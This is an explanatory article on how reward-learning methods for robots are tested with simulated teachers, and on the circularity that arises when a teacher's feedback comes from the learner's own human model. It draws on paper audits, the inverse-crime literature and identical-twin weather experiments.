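# Circular tests of reward learning: when the simulated teacher is built from the learner's own model of people

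## How reward learners are tested with simulated teachers

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for finding out what a person wants a machine to do. It is usually used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number, the reward, to each situation and action. This rule is easy to write for a board game but hard to write for a household robot, and a rule that leaves something out can lead to behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. A *reward learner* is an algorithm that infers a reward function from a person's feedback, instead of using a hand-written one, and then acts on it.

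*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The reward depends on four quantities, called features: the arm's distance from a laptop, its height above the table, its distance from a nearby person, and how upright the cup stays. The reward at each moment is a weighted sum of the features, and the reward of a whole movement is the total over its moments. Learning the reward therefore means learning the weights, which set how much each feature matters relative to the others. To learn them, the robot shows a person two short clips of possible movements, and the person picks the better one. Each answer narrows the range of plausible weights a little.

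Comparisons are one kind of feedback. The person could also demonstrate the movement, push the arm off a bad course, rate a clip from one to five, or hit a stop button. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, separate instruction, where the person tells the machine what to do, from evaluation, where the person tells it how well it is doing. A demonstration is instruction, and a comparison is evaluation.

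### From an answer to a reward function

A click on clip A is not yet information about weights. To get from one to the other, the learner needs an assumption about how people click. This assumption is its *human model*: for any reward function the person might have, it states how likely each piece of feedback would be. Every method of this kind needs one, as Lindner and El-Assady point out, and one of the most common choices is the Boltzmann distribution. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

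P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the person stops making errors.

With two clips there are two options. The value of each is its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards along the clip; call these R_A and R_B. The probability of choosing A is then exp(βR_A) divided by exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B). Dividing top and bottom by exp(βR_A) gives the form that most papers use:

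P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 article on paired comparisons. Suppose clip A is better by 1. At β = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the person picks A 73% of the time. At β = 5, exp(−5) is about 0.007, and the person picks A 99.3% of the time. Errors are more likely when the clips are closer in value. If A is better by only 0.1, the person with β = 5 picks A just 62% of the time.

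β and the difference in return enter the formula only as a product. Multiplying every reward by five therefore has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 5, and a value of β in a paper means nothing until one knows the scale of the rewards. Merker and colleagues fix the scale by capping the length of the weight vector at 1. Many researchers leave β out of the formula altogether, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fix it by rule of thumb, according to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*.

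Researchers give different reasons for using this formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a justification from the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the distribution that assumes the least beyond what is already fixed. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues cite support from psychology and neuroscience. Lindner and El-Assady say that simple human models keep the learning problem tractable, though they also think this model is wrong about people.

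The formula is also useful because it covers other kinds of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that demonstrations, corrections and even switching the robot off can be treated as choices of this sort, often implicit ones, with only the list of options changing. In a demonstration, the person chooses an action at every step, and the value of an action includes the reward that can still follow from it. With an emergency stop, the options are the moments at which the person could have pressed the button.

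Given a human model, a learner can infer a reward function from a person's answers in two standard ways. With maximum likelihood, it looks for the reward function under which those answers are most probable. When the reward function is a neural network, the training program adjusts it step by step to raise that probability. With Bayes' rule, the learner starts with a probability for every candidate reward function, multiplies each by the probability of the observed answer under that candidate, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

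An example shows how β affects updates under Bayes' rule. Suppose two equally probable sets of weights remain for the coffee arm. The first puts most weight on keeping clear of the person and scores clip A higher by 1. The second favours keeping clear of the laptop and scores clip B higher by 1. The person picks A. If the learner assumes β = 1, the probability of the first set rises from 50% to 73%, and a second such answer raises it to 88%. If the learner assumes β = 5, the first answer alone raises it to 99.3%. So β, which describes the person, also determines how much the learner trusts each click. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) explains that in the limit of infinite β, every answer becomes a hard constraint, so choosing A rules out any set of weights that ranks B higher.

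### Why researchers simulate the teacher

The obvious way to test a reward learner is to have people teach it, but this takes time and money. In the 2019 study, Bıyık and colleagues compared two ways of choosing questions. In simulation, they used 100 randomly drawn reward functions in four tasks. With people, they had 15 participants for two of the simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot, and each participant answered 30 questions per task. A developer testing whether a new setting improves a learner cannot bring participants back for every change. Simulated feedback is also easy for others to reproduce, which is a reason *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) gives for using it.

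More money would not solve the other problem with testing on real people, which is that nobody can look up a person's true reward function to check the learner's answer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, consider collecting pairs of behaviour and reward function from volunteers and testing whether the learner can predict one from the other. However, the experimenters would have to infer those reward functions from what the volunteers did or reported, and for that they would need a human model of their own. If that model is wrong, the reward functions used to grade the learner are wrong too, and the experiment would not reveal the error. Experimenters also cannot make a volunteer short-sighted one day and over-optimistic the next to see how each bias affects the learner.

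A *simulated teacher* avoids both problems. It is a program that gives feedback in place of a person, computed from a reward function that the experimenter chose, called the *ground-truth reward*. The feedback is instant, and the experimenter knows exactly what the learner should learn.

### The standard test, step by step

For example, *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for learning from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together.

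1. Fix a reward. The tasks are small grid mazes and standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a spacecraft. Each has a reward function, and this becomes the ground truth.
2. Generate feedback. The experimenters record behaviour in the task and cut it into clips, 10 steps long in the mazes and 32 elsewhere. For each pair of clips they compute the average reward per step, put the two averages into the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 5, and draw an answer at random with the resulting probability. The mazes get 64 such answers and the control problems 256.
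3. Hide the reward. The learner receives the clips and the answers, but not the numbers behind them.
4. Learn. The learner fits a reward function to the answers, in this case with a fast approximation to Bayes' rule.
5. Train a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much of the *learned* reward as possible.
6. Score that policy on the *ground-truth* reward. A score of 0 is what random behaviour earns, and 100 is what a policy earns after training directly on the ground truth.

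With comparisons alone, the method scored 92.2 on the pole task and 47.5 on the landing task. With demonstrations alone, it scored 115.7 on the landing task. Scores can exceed 100 because the reference policy is only approximately optimal.

The last two steps vary between papers. Merker and colleagues train no policy. They use the learned reward to rank a set of movements the learner has not seen, take the top 20, and report their average ground-truth reward. Bıyık and colleagues measure the angle between the vectors of learned and true weights. Chan and colleagues measure the probability that the learner finally assigns to the true reward. These scores measure slightly different things and can disagree. In one of the mazes, the combination of feedback that produced the reward function closest to the true one, by the MAVRL paper's distance measure, led to a policy that earned 82.3. Another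 combination at nearly the same distance led to a policy that earned 100. For someone who will let the machine act, the score in step 6 is the one that matters, because a reward function can be wrong in ways that never affect behaviour.

### Where the circle closes

Step 2 needs a formula that turns a reward function into answers, and Step 4 needs a formula that gives the probability of an answer under a candidate reward function. The experimenter can use the same formula for both. Baur and colleagues do this in their main experiments, where the simulated teacher and the learner both use Bradley–Terry with β = 5. They acknowledge that the feedback is synthetic and that real people may be biased or inconsistent in ways it does not capture.

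The teacher's and learner's formulas can be the same even when a paper prints them differently. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built around teachers with deliberate flaws, includes in the teacher's formula a β and a discount that makes early moments in a clip count for less. The learner's formula has neither. One of the benchmark's teachers has β set to 1 and the discount turned off, which makes its formula identical to the learner's.

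The simulated teacher and the learner can share the form of the reward function as well as the choice formula. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tests learning from a mixed crowd of reliable, random and hostile teachers. Its ground-truth reward is a sum of one particular curved function of the clip's features, and the learner fits a reward of the same form, with only the parameters unknown. The coffee arm is similar. Its true reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner searches over weighted sums of a list that contains all of those features and some irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple.

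Then there is the choice of questions. A comparison yields at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, note, so many learners pick each pair of clips with care. A common rule, which Bıyık and colleagues proposed for comparisons in 2019, is to ask the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the reward were known)

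The first term is large when the learner cannot predict what the person will say. The second is large when the person would waver between the answers anyway, so the learner would gain little from asking. The learner computes both terms from its human model. In the coffee arm example, the two clips differ by 1 in opposite directions under the two candidates. The learner cannot predict which clip the person will pick, so the first term is one bit. At β = 5 the second term is 0.06 bits, so the learner expects to gain 0.94 bits from the question. At β = 1 the second term is 0.84 bits, and the expected gain from the same question falls to 0.16 bits.

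In the coffee-arm simulation, Merker and colleagues draw the simulated person's answers from a version of Bradley–Terry with a separate β for each feature, which describes how much attention the person pays to it. The learner uses the same formula to interpret those answers and to predict them when choosing the next question. The formula predicts that people err on close calls, so the rule for choosing questions avoids them. The simulated person errs on exactly those calls because its answers come from the same formula.

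The method also includes a spoken hint. The arm can say that it is unsure about, for example, the distance to the person, and ask the teacher to focus on that. The learner then assumes that the teacher ignores every other feature, and sets β to zero for those features. The simulated person does ignore them, every time. A human who hears the same request may still pay attention to the laptop. The authors tested the hint with 12 human participants in a separate study.

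A *matching teacher* is a simulated teacher that generates feedback from the learner's own human model. Researchers in other fields that reconstruct hidden causes from measurements call testing a method on data from its own model an "inverse crime". An experimenter can do this without bad intent, and software makes it easy. APReL, a code library for learning from comparisons, has separate slots for the user who answers and the learner's model of that user. In the introductory example in APReL's documentation, the first slot holds a real person and the second holds a Boltzmann-rational model, called a softmax user there. The library also accepts simulated users, so an experimenter who puts the softmax user in both slots has a matching teacher.

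## Checking whether a test is circular

With APReL, a teacher that matches the learner's model is visible in two lines of code. A match is harder to spot in a paper, because the teacher's formula may be in an appendix, the learner's may appear only as a loss function, and the two may use different symbols. The following check works on a paper or on one's own code.

1. Find the line that produces the simulated answer and write it as a probability, with the ground-truth reward in it. If the program simply picks the better clip, that clip has probability 1.
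2. Find the probability that the learner gives to the same answer. If the paper shows only a loss function, work backwards: the usual cross-entropy loss on two predicted returns is Bradley–Terry with β = 1.
3. Put the ground-truth reward into the learner's formula and convert both formulas to the same units.
4. Compare the two layer by layer, with the table below.
5. Run both formulas on the clips from the test. Note how far the probabilities differ, and on how many pairs the formulas favour different clips.

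The learner and the teacher can use the same formula written in different units. Baur and colleagues write the learner's formula with the total reward of a clip and the teacher's with the average reward per step. For ten-step clips, β = 5 on the average is the same as β = 0.5 on the total. Different formulas can also give nearly the same probabilities, which only a calculation would show. A teacher whose errors follow a bell curve does not use Bradley–Terry, but with a suitable β its probabilities always differ from Bradley–Terry's by less than one percentage point.

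### The layers of a human model

| Layer | What to ask | Example of a mismatch with a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity judged | What does the person assess? | The learner assumes partial return, but the teacher looks only at where the cup ends up. |
| Link from value to probability | How does a gap in value become a chance of being chosen? | The learner expects fewer errors on wider gaps, but the teacher errs on one answer in ten whatever the gap. |
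| Noise level | How reliable are the answers? | The learner assumes β = 5, but the teacher has β = 1. |
| Choice set | Which options did the person have? | The learner assumes that any path was possible, but the teacher's joystick allows only straight lines. |
| Reward features | Which aspects of the movement count? | The teacher penalises motor noise, which is not on the learner's list. |
| Beliefs about how the robot moves | What does the person expect the robot to do next? | The teacher presses stop late because it expects the arm to brake at once, but the arm coasts. |
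| Independence | Does one answer affect the next? | After twenty good clips, the teacher rejects one that it would have accepted at the start. |

The *choice set* is the set of options that the learner takes the person to be choosing among. For two clips on a screen it is obvious. For a demonstration it is not, because the learner has to compare the movement it saw with everything the person could have shown instead. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a user who steers an arm by joystick and cannot avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. Their learner uses the Boltzmann formula, where ξ is the demonstrated movement and r the reward:

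P(ξ) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′)), summed over every ξ′ in the choice set

An example shows how much the robot's conclusion depends on that sum. Suppose the robot thinks the user is equally likely to want to keep the coffee or to spill it, with one point of reward for each quarter of the cup kept or spilled, and that β = 1. The user spills three quarters of the cup. If the robot assumes that the user could have spilled any number of quarters from none to four, it infers an 88% probability that the user wanted to spill the coffee. If it knows that the user could only spill three quarters or the whole cup, it infers a 73% probability that the user wanted to keep the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, with an error-free person, too large a choice set can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, whereas the worst result of too small a set is that the robot learns nothing.

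The assumption that a teacher's answers are independent is easy to overlook because it seldom has its own symbol. The learner makes it by multiplying the probabilities of separate answers together. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used recorded ratings from 50 people who watched programs learn three games. Similar clips received very different ratings, and Ji and Chen think the raters' expectations rose as the programs improved. Their plots show the inconsistency but do not separate rising expectations from carelessness. The distinction matters because a simulated teacher that draws each answer independently from a fixed formula can imitate carelessness if its β is low, but it cannot imitate a standard that changes over time.

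### Four grades of overlap

If the teacher and the learner share both the formula and its parameters, the test can reveal bugs, too few answers or badly chosen questions, but not a wrong model of people, because the simulated teacher behaves just as the learner's model assumes.

A teacher with the same formula and another β shows what happens when the learner trusts the answers too much or too little. This is a milder test than it looks. With a linear reward, the teacher's probabilities depend on β_T·w\* and the learner's on β_L·w, where w\* are the true weights and w the learned ones. The learner can therefore reproduce the teacher exactly by setting

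w = (β_T / β_L) · w\*

The learned weights are too large or too small, but their proportions are right, so the robot still prefers the right movement. The results get worse when something prevents this rescaling, such as a small number of answers, a cap on the length of the weight vector, or a second kind of feedback with its own β.

Baur and colleagues ran a test of this grade. They cut the teacher's β from 5 to 0.01 and left the learner's at 5. In one maze, the score from comparisons alone fell from 80 to 20. But at β = 0.01, a clip that is better by a full point is chosen only 50.25% of the time, so the answers were close to coin flips and no learner could have learned much from them. Measuring how much of the drop came from the wrong β would require training a second learner, with β = 0.01, on the same answers.

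The next grade keeps the formula and adds a disturbance. The simplest is to flip a share ε of the answers at random, which turns the probability P into

P′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

With ε = 0.1, β = 1 and a clip that is better by 5, the learner's model predicts a wrong answer 0.7% of the time, but the actual rate is 10.5%. Each wrong answer pulls the learner's estimate strongly away from the truth, because under its model people hardly ever miss so wide a gap. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) runs a test of this grade, adding random errors to the answers of several scripted users. Such tests cannot imitate a person who reliably prefers the worse clip. As long as ε is below one half, P′ exceeds one half exactly when P does, so the simulated teacher still chooses the better clip most of the time.

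A test that isn't circular needs a teacher whose formula differs from the learner's. The teacher can differ in the quantity judged, the choice set, the features, the beliefs or the independence of answers, since in general neither a new β nor random flips can reproduce these changes. Jonnavittula and Losey built such teachers by changing one part of the model. Their simulated people choose by the Boltzmann formula, but one sees only the nearby part of a map and another can steer only one of three cars at a time.

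*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) varies how the teacher values uncertain outcomes. A simulated robot moves among pedestrians, and each action has many possible outcomes. One teacher weighs the outcomes by their probabilities. The other follows cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that distorts both values and probabilities. With each teacher, the learner that assumed that teacher's rule lost less reward.

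The grade determines what a test can reveal but does not predict the result. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), on adapting a robot to its user, reports similar scores across four families of simulated users, but leaving out features that mattered to the reward sharply increased the errors in predicted preferences.

### Five robot papers

The papers below illustrate the audit. They are not a sample, and they give no basis for estimating how common matching teachers are.

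Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, simulate an arm with three to six links that has to cover two of four discs at once. The program previews a movement, and the simulated user, who alone knows the two targets, answers "satisfied" or "dissatisfied". In their notation, z is a candidate pair of targets, z\* the true pair, m the preview, B the pool of movements that it came from, and u the answer:

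teacher: draw u from P_B(u | z\*, B, m)

learner: new belief in z ∝ old belief in z × P_B(u | z, B, m)

If z\* replaces z, the two probabilities are identical. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the experiment a "controlled matched-model comparison" and not a test of real behaviour or of what happens when the user model is wrong. *From Weights to Words* (2026), a study of film choices and moral dilemmas, also says that its simulator "instantiates the generative model implicit in our inference procedure". It reports experiments with people alongside the simulations.

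For the coffee arm of Merker and colleagues, where φ_l is the clip's total on feature l, the equations are:

teacher: P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β_l w\*_l (φ_l(A) − φ_l(B))))

learner: P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β_l w_l (φ_l(A) − φ_l(B))))

When the robot gives no hint, both sides set every β_l to the same constant, so the formula and the parameters match. Before the comparisons, though, the robot receives ten demonstrations from a simulated demonstrator that completely ignores one or two features. The standard learner takes these demonstrations at face value, while the new method tries to detect the ignored features and discards what the demonstrations seem to show about them. The new method beat the standard one by 13% after five questions, averaged over 20 configurations. Part of this gain comes from expecting the flaw that the experimenters built in, so an audit should cover the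 baselines as well as the new method.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, teach an arm that, for example, distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot. The simulated person compares two still states, s₁ and s₂:

learner: P(s₁ over s₂) = exp(r(s₁)) / (exp(r(s₁)) + exp(r(s₂)))

teacher: the same Bradley–Terry form with the ground-truth reward, except that it answers "equivalent" when the two values are closer than a threshold

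The Bradley–Terry model allows only two answers, so the tie rule makes the simulated teacher depart from it. This probably helps the learner, because it replaces near coin flips with a reliable report that two states are close in value. The paper states that it uses Bradley–Terry for both the teacher and the learner, and it also reports a study with 12 people.

In Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, the two sides look unrelated:

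learner: P(A over B) = exp(Σ r̂(A)) / (exp(Σ r̂(A)) + exp(Σ r̂(B))), where r̂ is the learned reward

teacher: choose the clip that is better under the ground-truth reward

The teacher's rule contains no probability, but it is Bradley–Terry with β at infinity, so it counts as the same formula with a different β. A learner with β = 1 can approach this rule by scaling up its rewards, and training on error-free answers pushes it to do so. Cao and colleagues limit this scaling by bounding the learned part of the reward between −1 and 1.

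They also note that real people give noisy answers and test two noisy teachers from B-Pref on a button-pressing task. The "stochastic" teacher, if it uses that benchmark's settings, draws its answers from the learner's own formula, so this robustness check is closer to a matching test than the main experiment is. The mistaken teacher adds a disturbance by giving some wrong answers. When 10% of its answers were wrong, the baseline succeeded in 16% of trials and the new method, with a hand-written starting reward, in 98.8%. At 15%, these figures fell to 2.3% and 46%.

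Sometimes a paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether its test is circular. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) teach a delivery robot which routes people like. Their learner uses the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. They give each of ten simulated users a different set of true weights but do not state how these users answer. The paper defines both an error-free answer and a noisy one, and either would fit the experiment, so one would have to read the code to find out which was used.

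### Where a match can hide

The two formulas do not show how the experimenters chose the learner's settings. In a comparison with equal amounts of feedback, Baur and colleagues tried 125 to 200 settings for each combination of task and feedback. They trained the reward model 10 or 20 times per setting and kept the setting whose policy earned the highest return. Every method got the same search, which keeps the comparison between methods fair. But the search and the test used the same teacher, and the score came from a reward that no real user could supply. Experimenters can fix this in their own code by tuning with one teacher and testing with another.

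The learner's model of people can also enter a test through the choice of questions. Tung and colleagues trace this to a 2017 paper by Sadigh and colleagues, who picked the question expected to change the learner's beliefs about the reward the most. Their rule uses the human model to predict the answer. Bıyık and colleagues replaced the rule with information gain, partly to make the questions easier to answer, but information gain relies on the model in the same way. Paterson, Tung and their colleagues also use information gain.

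The same model can then affect the score. Tung and colleagues report that their method selects questions with higher information gain and that its uncertainty about the weights falls faster. Both quantities are computed from the learner's own beliefs, and a learner with a wrong human model can become certain too. In Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations, robots with too large a choice set were overconfident. Tung and colleagues' other measure, performance loss, is safer because it depends on the ground truth. On unfamiliar grid maps, their method had a loss of 0.7%, against 4.4% for the best alternative. *CRED* (2026), a later version of the work, also uses a measure that depends on the ground truth, the correlation between estimated and true rewards.

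A test can also give the learner information about the true reward's features. Tung and colleagues state that their robot knows the true features and has to learn only the weights. In one experiment, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tell their learner which feature depends on context, while the baselines have to discover it. Cao and colleagues start their learner from a hand-written reward made of two distances, from hand to object and from object to goal, and the ground-truth rewards use much the same distances. The method still reached 100% success when they reversed the sign of the starting reward, so the learner can correct a wrong sign, but the reversed reward still contains the right distances. Their trial with a random starting reward is a better check, and they report that the method also worked there.

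Finally, a test with a physical robot or human participants can still depend partly on simulation. Cao and colleagues ran their policies on a real arm, but they had trained them in simulation on answers computed from the true reward. In a separate experiment, they had five volunteers compare clips, with each clip's cumulative reward displayed above it. They meant the number only as a rough guide, but a volunteer who followed it would have behaved much like the scripted teacher. In Merker and colleagues' study, the 12 participants chose between the clips themselves, but the earlier flawed demonstrations came from the simulated person, and the experimenters told the robot which feature that person had ignored.

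## What a test with a matching teacher can and cannot show

A test with a matching teacher shows only whether the learner would find out what people want if they behaved exactly as it assumes. This is worth checking before paying participants, but the result does not estimate how well the learner will do with them.

### What the test is good for

Suppose a programmer subtracts two returns in the wrong order, so that the learner raises the probability of the clip that the person rejected. With real participants, the learned reward would look odd, but the fault could be in the program, the human model or the participants. With a matching teacher, the learned weights have reversed signs, and only the program can be at fault. *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes*, a textbook chapter on recovering signals from measurements, recommends simulated data because it lets a developer test each part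 of the code separately. Similarly, Trad and Sanchez, in *Toward Realistic Modelling, Imaging and Inversion Testing* (2023), consider data with a known answer essential for catching subtle errors in new code for seismic imaging, which maps underground rock from reflected waves.

A more demanding check is parameter recovery. The experimenter picks true weights, generates answers, lets the learner estimate the weights, and repeats this with more and more answers. Statistical theory predicts how fast the error should shrink. Take one unknown weight with a true value of 1, clips that differ by 1 in the feature concerned, and β = 1. The standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is then about

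1 / √(n · P · (1 − P))

where n is the number of answers and P = 0.73 is the chance that the teacher picks the better clip. That gives 0.23 for 100 answers and 0.11 for 400. If the estimates scatter much more widely than this, or if the error stops falling as answers accumulate, the program has a bug, the optimiser stops too early, or the answers do not contain enough information to fix the reward.

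A test with a matching teacher can also check the confidence of a learner that uses Bayes' rule. The experimenter draws each true reward from the learner's own starting probabilities, runs the test many times, and collects the cases in which the learner gave some reward a probability of 90%. That reward should be the true one in 90% of those cases. Bayes' rule guarantees this when the teacher matches, so any departure indicates a bug or an overly crude approximation.

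The matching test also measures a best case. Trad and Sanchez processed simulated seismic data from an outside source, whose program they did not have, and then data they had simulated themselves for the same rock and instrument positions. Their own data gave a clear image of all the small reservoirs around a body of salt, which they treat as an upper limit on quality. Their data also had the advantage of containing no echoes from the surface, which they think mattered most.

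Such a limit can help researchers avoid a wasted study of a reward learner. If a method needs 500 comparisons from a matching teacher, a study in which each participant answers 30 will probably fail. The limit is not strict, because people who make fewer errors than the model assumes, or who report ties instead of guessing, can be easier to learn from than the matching teacher.

### The inverse crime

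An *inverse problem* is the task of recovering a hidden cause from its measured effects, such as working out an object's shape from the sound waves it scatters. Reward learning is also an inverse problem, in which the reward is the hidden cause and the teacher's answers are the measured effects. The name "inverse crime" for testing a method on data from its own model comes from David Colton and Rainer Kress's 1992 textbook on scattering. They warned that such a test leads to trivial inversions, and they asked for a simulating program with "no connection" to the inverting one.

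A set of course notes on computational imaging, *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, contains an equation for what goes missing. In slightly simplified form, where x is the hidden object, K the model used to reconstruct it, and K_sim the process that produced the data:

measurement = Kx + (K_sim x − Kx) + noise

The term in brackets is the model's error. If K_sim and K are the same, this term is zero for every x, so testing on more objects cannot show how the method performs when the model is wrong. In reward learning, the corresponding term is the gap between the teacher's real choice probabilities and those in the learner's formula. If the simulated teacher uses the same formula, this gap is zero whether the learner is tested on ten random reward functions or a hundred.

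An example in the textbook chapter blurs a signal, samples it at 64 points and removes the blur with the exact inverse of the matrix that created it. The reconstruction is perfect. The same method fails when the data are simulated on a finer grid and with a slightly wider blur, 0.041 instead of 0.04. Because the grid and the blur changed together, the example does not show how much damage the wider blur did by itself.

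Adding 1% random noise to the matched data also ruined the reconstruction. Noise can therefore expose an unstable method, but Trad and Sanchez warn against relying on it to fix the inverse crime. Random errors tend to average out over many measurements, whereas an error in the model biases the results in the same direction every time. A Boltzmann-rational teacher is already noisy, but its noise is exactly the kind built into the learner's model.

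Wirgin's *The inverse crime* (2004) disputes that such inversions are always trivial. The simplest case has one unknown number, φ, and one measurement, a₁φ + a₂φ². Inverting the measurement with the same formula gives two solutions, φ and −φ − a₁/a₂, which fit the data equally well. Wirgin also considers inferring a mirror's position from the wave it reflects. Positions half a wavelength apart produce the same reflection, so even a perfect model and noise-free data leave infinitely many candidates. A measurement at another frequency singles out the true position, because the false ones move when the frequency changes. In this example, committing the inverse crime reveals that one measurement is not enough and suggests which measurement to add.

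Wirgin also objected to the demand for "no connection". If the data follow the quadratic formula and the inversion uses only its linear part, the single solution is φ + (a₂/a₁)φ². With φ = 0.4 and a₂/a₁ = 0.5, that is 0.48, or 20% too high. Wirgin concluded that anyone who wants an accurate reconstruction should not use an unconnected model. This is sound advice for choosing a model to invert with, but someone testing a method needs to know how large the error would be if the model were wrong, which in this example is 20%. Although its answer is wrong, the mismatched inversion also looks tidier than the matched one because it yields one solution instead of two.

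### Identical twins in weather forecasting

Weather researchers faced the same problem when they had to judge satellites that didn't exist yet. *Observing System Simulation Experiments*, by Masutani, Schlatter and colleagues, describes the method. A long run of a weather model, called the nature run, stands in for the real atmosphere. Researchers take simulated measurements from it, add errors, feed the measurements into a forecasting system, and compare the forecasts with the nature run.

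In the early experiments, one model produced both the nature run and the forecasts, which researchers call an *identical twin* experiment. Forecast errors then come only from starting with a slightly wrong state of the atmosphere, not from the model misrepresenting how the atmosphere works. Masutani and colleagues report that this setup makes forecasts look too good.

In *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting*, Privé and Errico (2013) measured how much a matching model exaggerates forecast accuracy. They tested NASA's forecasting system on simulated weather from a European model and on simulated weather from NASA's own model, the "identical twin" experiment. Outside the tropics, the matching model added about two days of forecast skill, so five-day forecasts were about as accurate as three-day forecasts in the other experiment. In the tropics, the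 gain was more than three days.

The twin and the experiment with the European nature run also differed in how much error-free instruments would help. When Privé and Errico left out the measurement errors, forecasts in the twin improved by the equivalent of about 12 hours throughout the five days. With the European nature run, very little of the improvement remained after the first day, because errors in the model outweighed it. A funder who saw only the twin's results would overestimate the value of precise instruments. Privé and Errico used the twin properly, by running it alongside the other experiment to isolate the effect of model error.

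An identical twin can also put options in the wrong order. Yu, Fennel and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments*, compared the two designs in a model of the Gulf of Mexico. They corrected the model with simulated satellite readings of the height and temperature of the sea surface, and measured how far the errors fell:

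| Quantity | Error reduction, identical twin | Error reduction, truth from a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 45% | 29% |
| Salinity | 21% | 11% |
| Current velocity | 46% | 25% |

Yu and colleagues then added readings from instruments that measure temperature and salinity at depth. When the simulated truth came from a different model, the most extensive set of readings raised the reduction in salinity error from 11% to 23%. The extra readings helped much less in the identical twin. They explain that both of its runs used the same model, so the surface data alone had already corrected the deeper water far more than in the other experiment. Someone who used the identical twin to plan a budget would buy too few of these instruments. A reward-learning test that compares kinds of feedback, or rules for choosing questions, could mislead in the same way, although an ocean model is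 only an analogy for a person giving feedback.

Yu and colleagues had also checked beforehand that their twins were realistic. The error in sea-surface height grew at nearly the same rate in the identical twin (0.040 cm a day) as it did against real satellite data (0.042 cm a day), but the twin was still misleading. Similarly, a simulated teacher that makes as many mistakes as real people could make them on different questions than people do.

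The usual remedy is to take the nature run from a different model. In a 1986 review, Arnold and Dey recommended "fraternal twins", in which the two models differ, though less than a forecasting model differs from the real atmosphere. To reduce the remaining similarity, one forecasting centre can produce the nature run and another can run the tests. Masutani and colleagues add a calibration step, in which researchers check that an existing instrument improves the simulated forecasts about as much as it improves real ones. Even so, *Robustness of Observing System Simulation Experiments* (Privé, McGrath-Spangler and colleagues, 2023) describes too little model error as a common problem in such experiments.

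### Where the learner ends up with unlimited answers

The mathematics of maximum likelihood shows which errors more data can remove. Let q be the probability that the teacher picks clip A over clip B, and let p be the probability that the learner's formula gives for some set of weights. The learner looks for the weights that make the average logarithm of the probability of each answer as large as possible. As answers accumulate, this average approaches

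(a constant that does not depend on the weights) − D(q‖p)

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the real ones. For a choice between two clips it is

D(q‖p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The KL divergence D is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising D. With many pairs of clips, the learner minimises an average of D, weighted by how often each pair comes up. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this for the Bradley–Terry model.

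If the teacher matches, the true reward makes every D zero. With enough answers, the learner then recovers the teacher's choice probabilities for every pair of clips it sees. Recovering the reward also requires that it be *identifiable*. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines a reward as identifiable if, given unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips, the best-fitting reward function always leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. It is not identifiable if two reward functions produce the same answers but call for different behaviour.

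With a teacher that does not match, there may be no weights that make every D zero. The learner still converges to the weights whose predictions are closest on average. The econometrician Halbert White published the general result in *Maximum likelihood estimation of misspecified models* (1982), and Stanford's statistics lecture notes, *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), give a short derivation. White showed that the estimate approaches a well-defined limit, which may not be the value the researcher wants. More answers reduce the scatter around that limit but do not move the limit closer to the true value. The standard significance tests also become invalid.

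The rewards that best predict the teacher's choices can still put the options in the wrong order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) has a three-item example in which Bradley–Terry ranks an inferior item first. In a similar example with round numbers, A, B and C are three movements, listed from best to worst. A's advantage is hard to see, so the teacher picks A over either B or C only 55% of the time. The difference between B and C is obvious, so the teacher picks B over C 90% of the time. In each pair, the better movement wins most of the comparisons.

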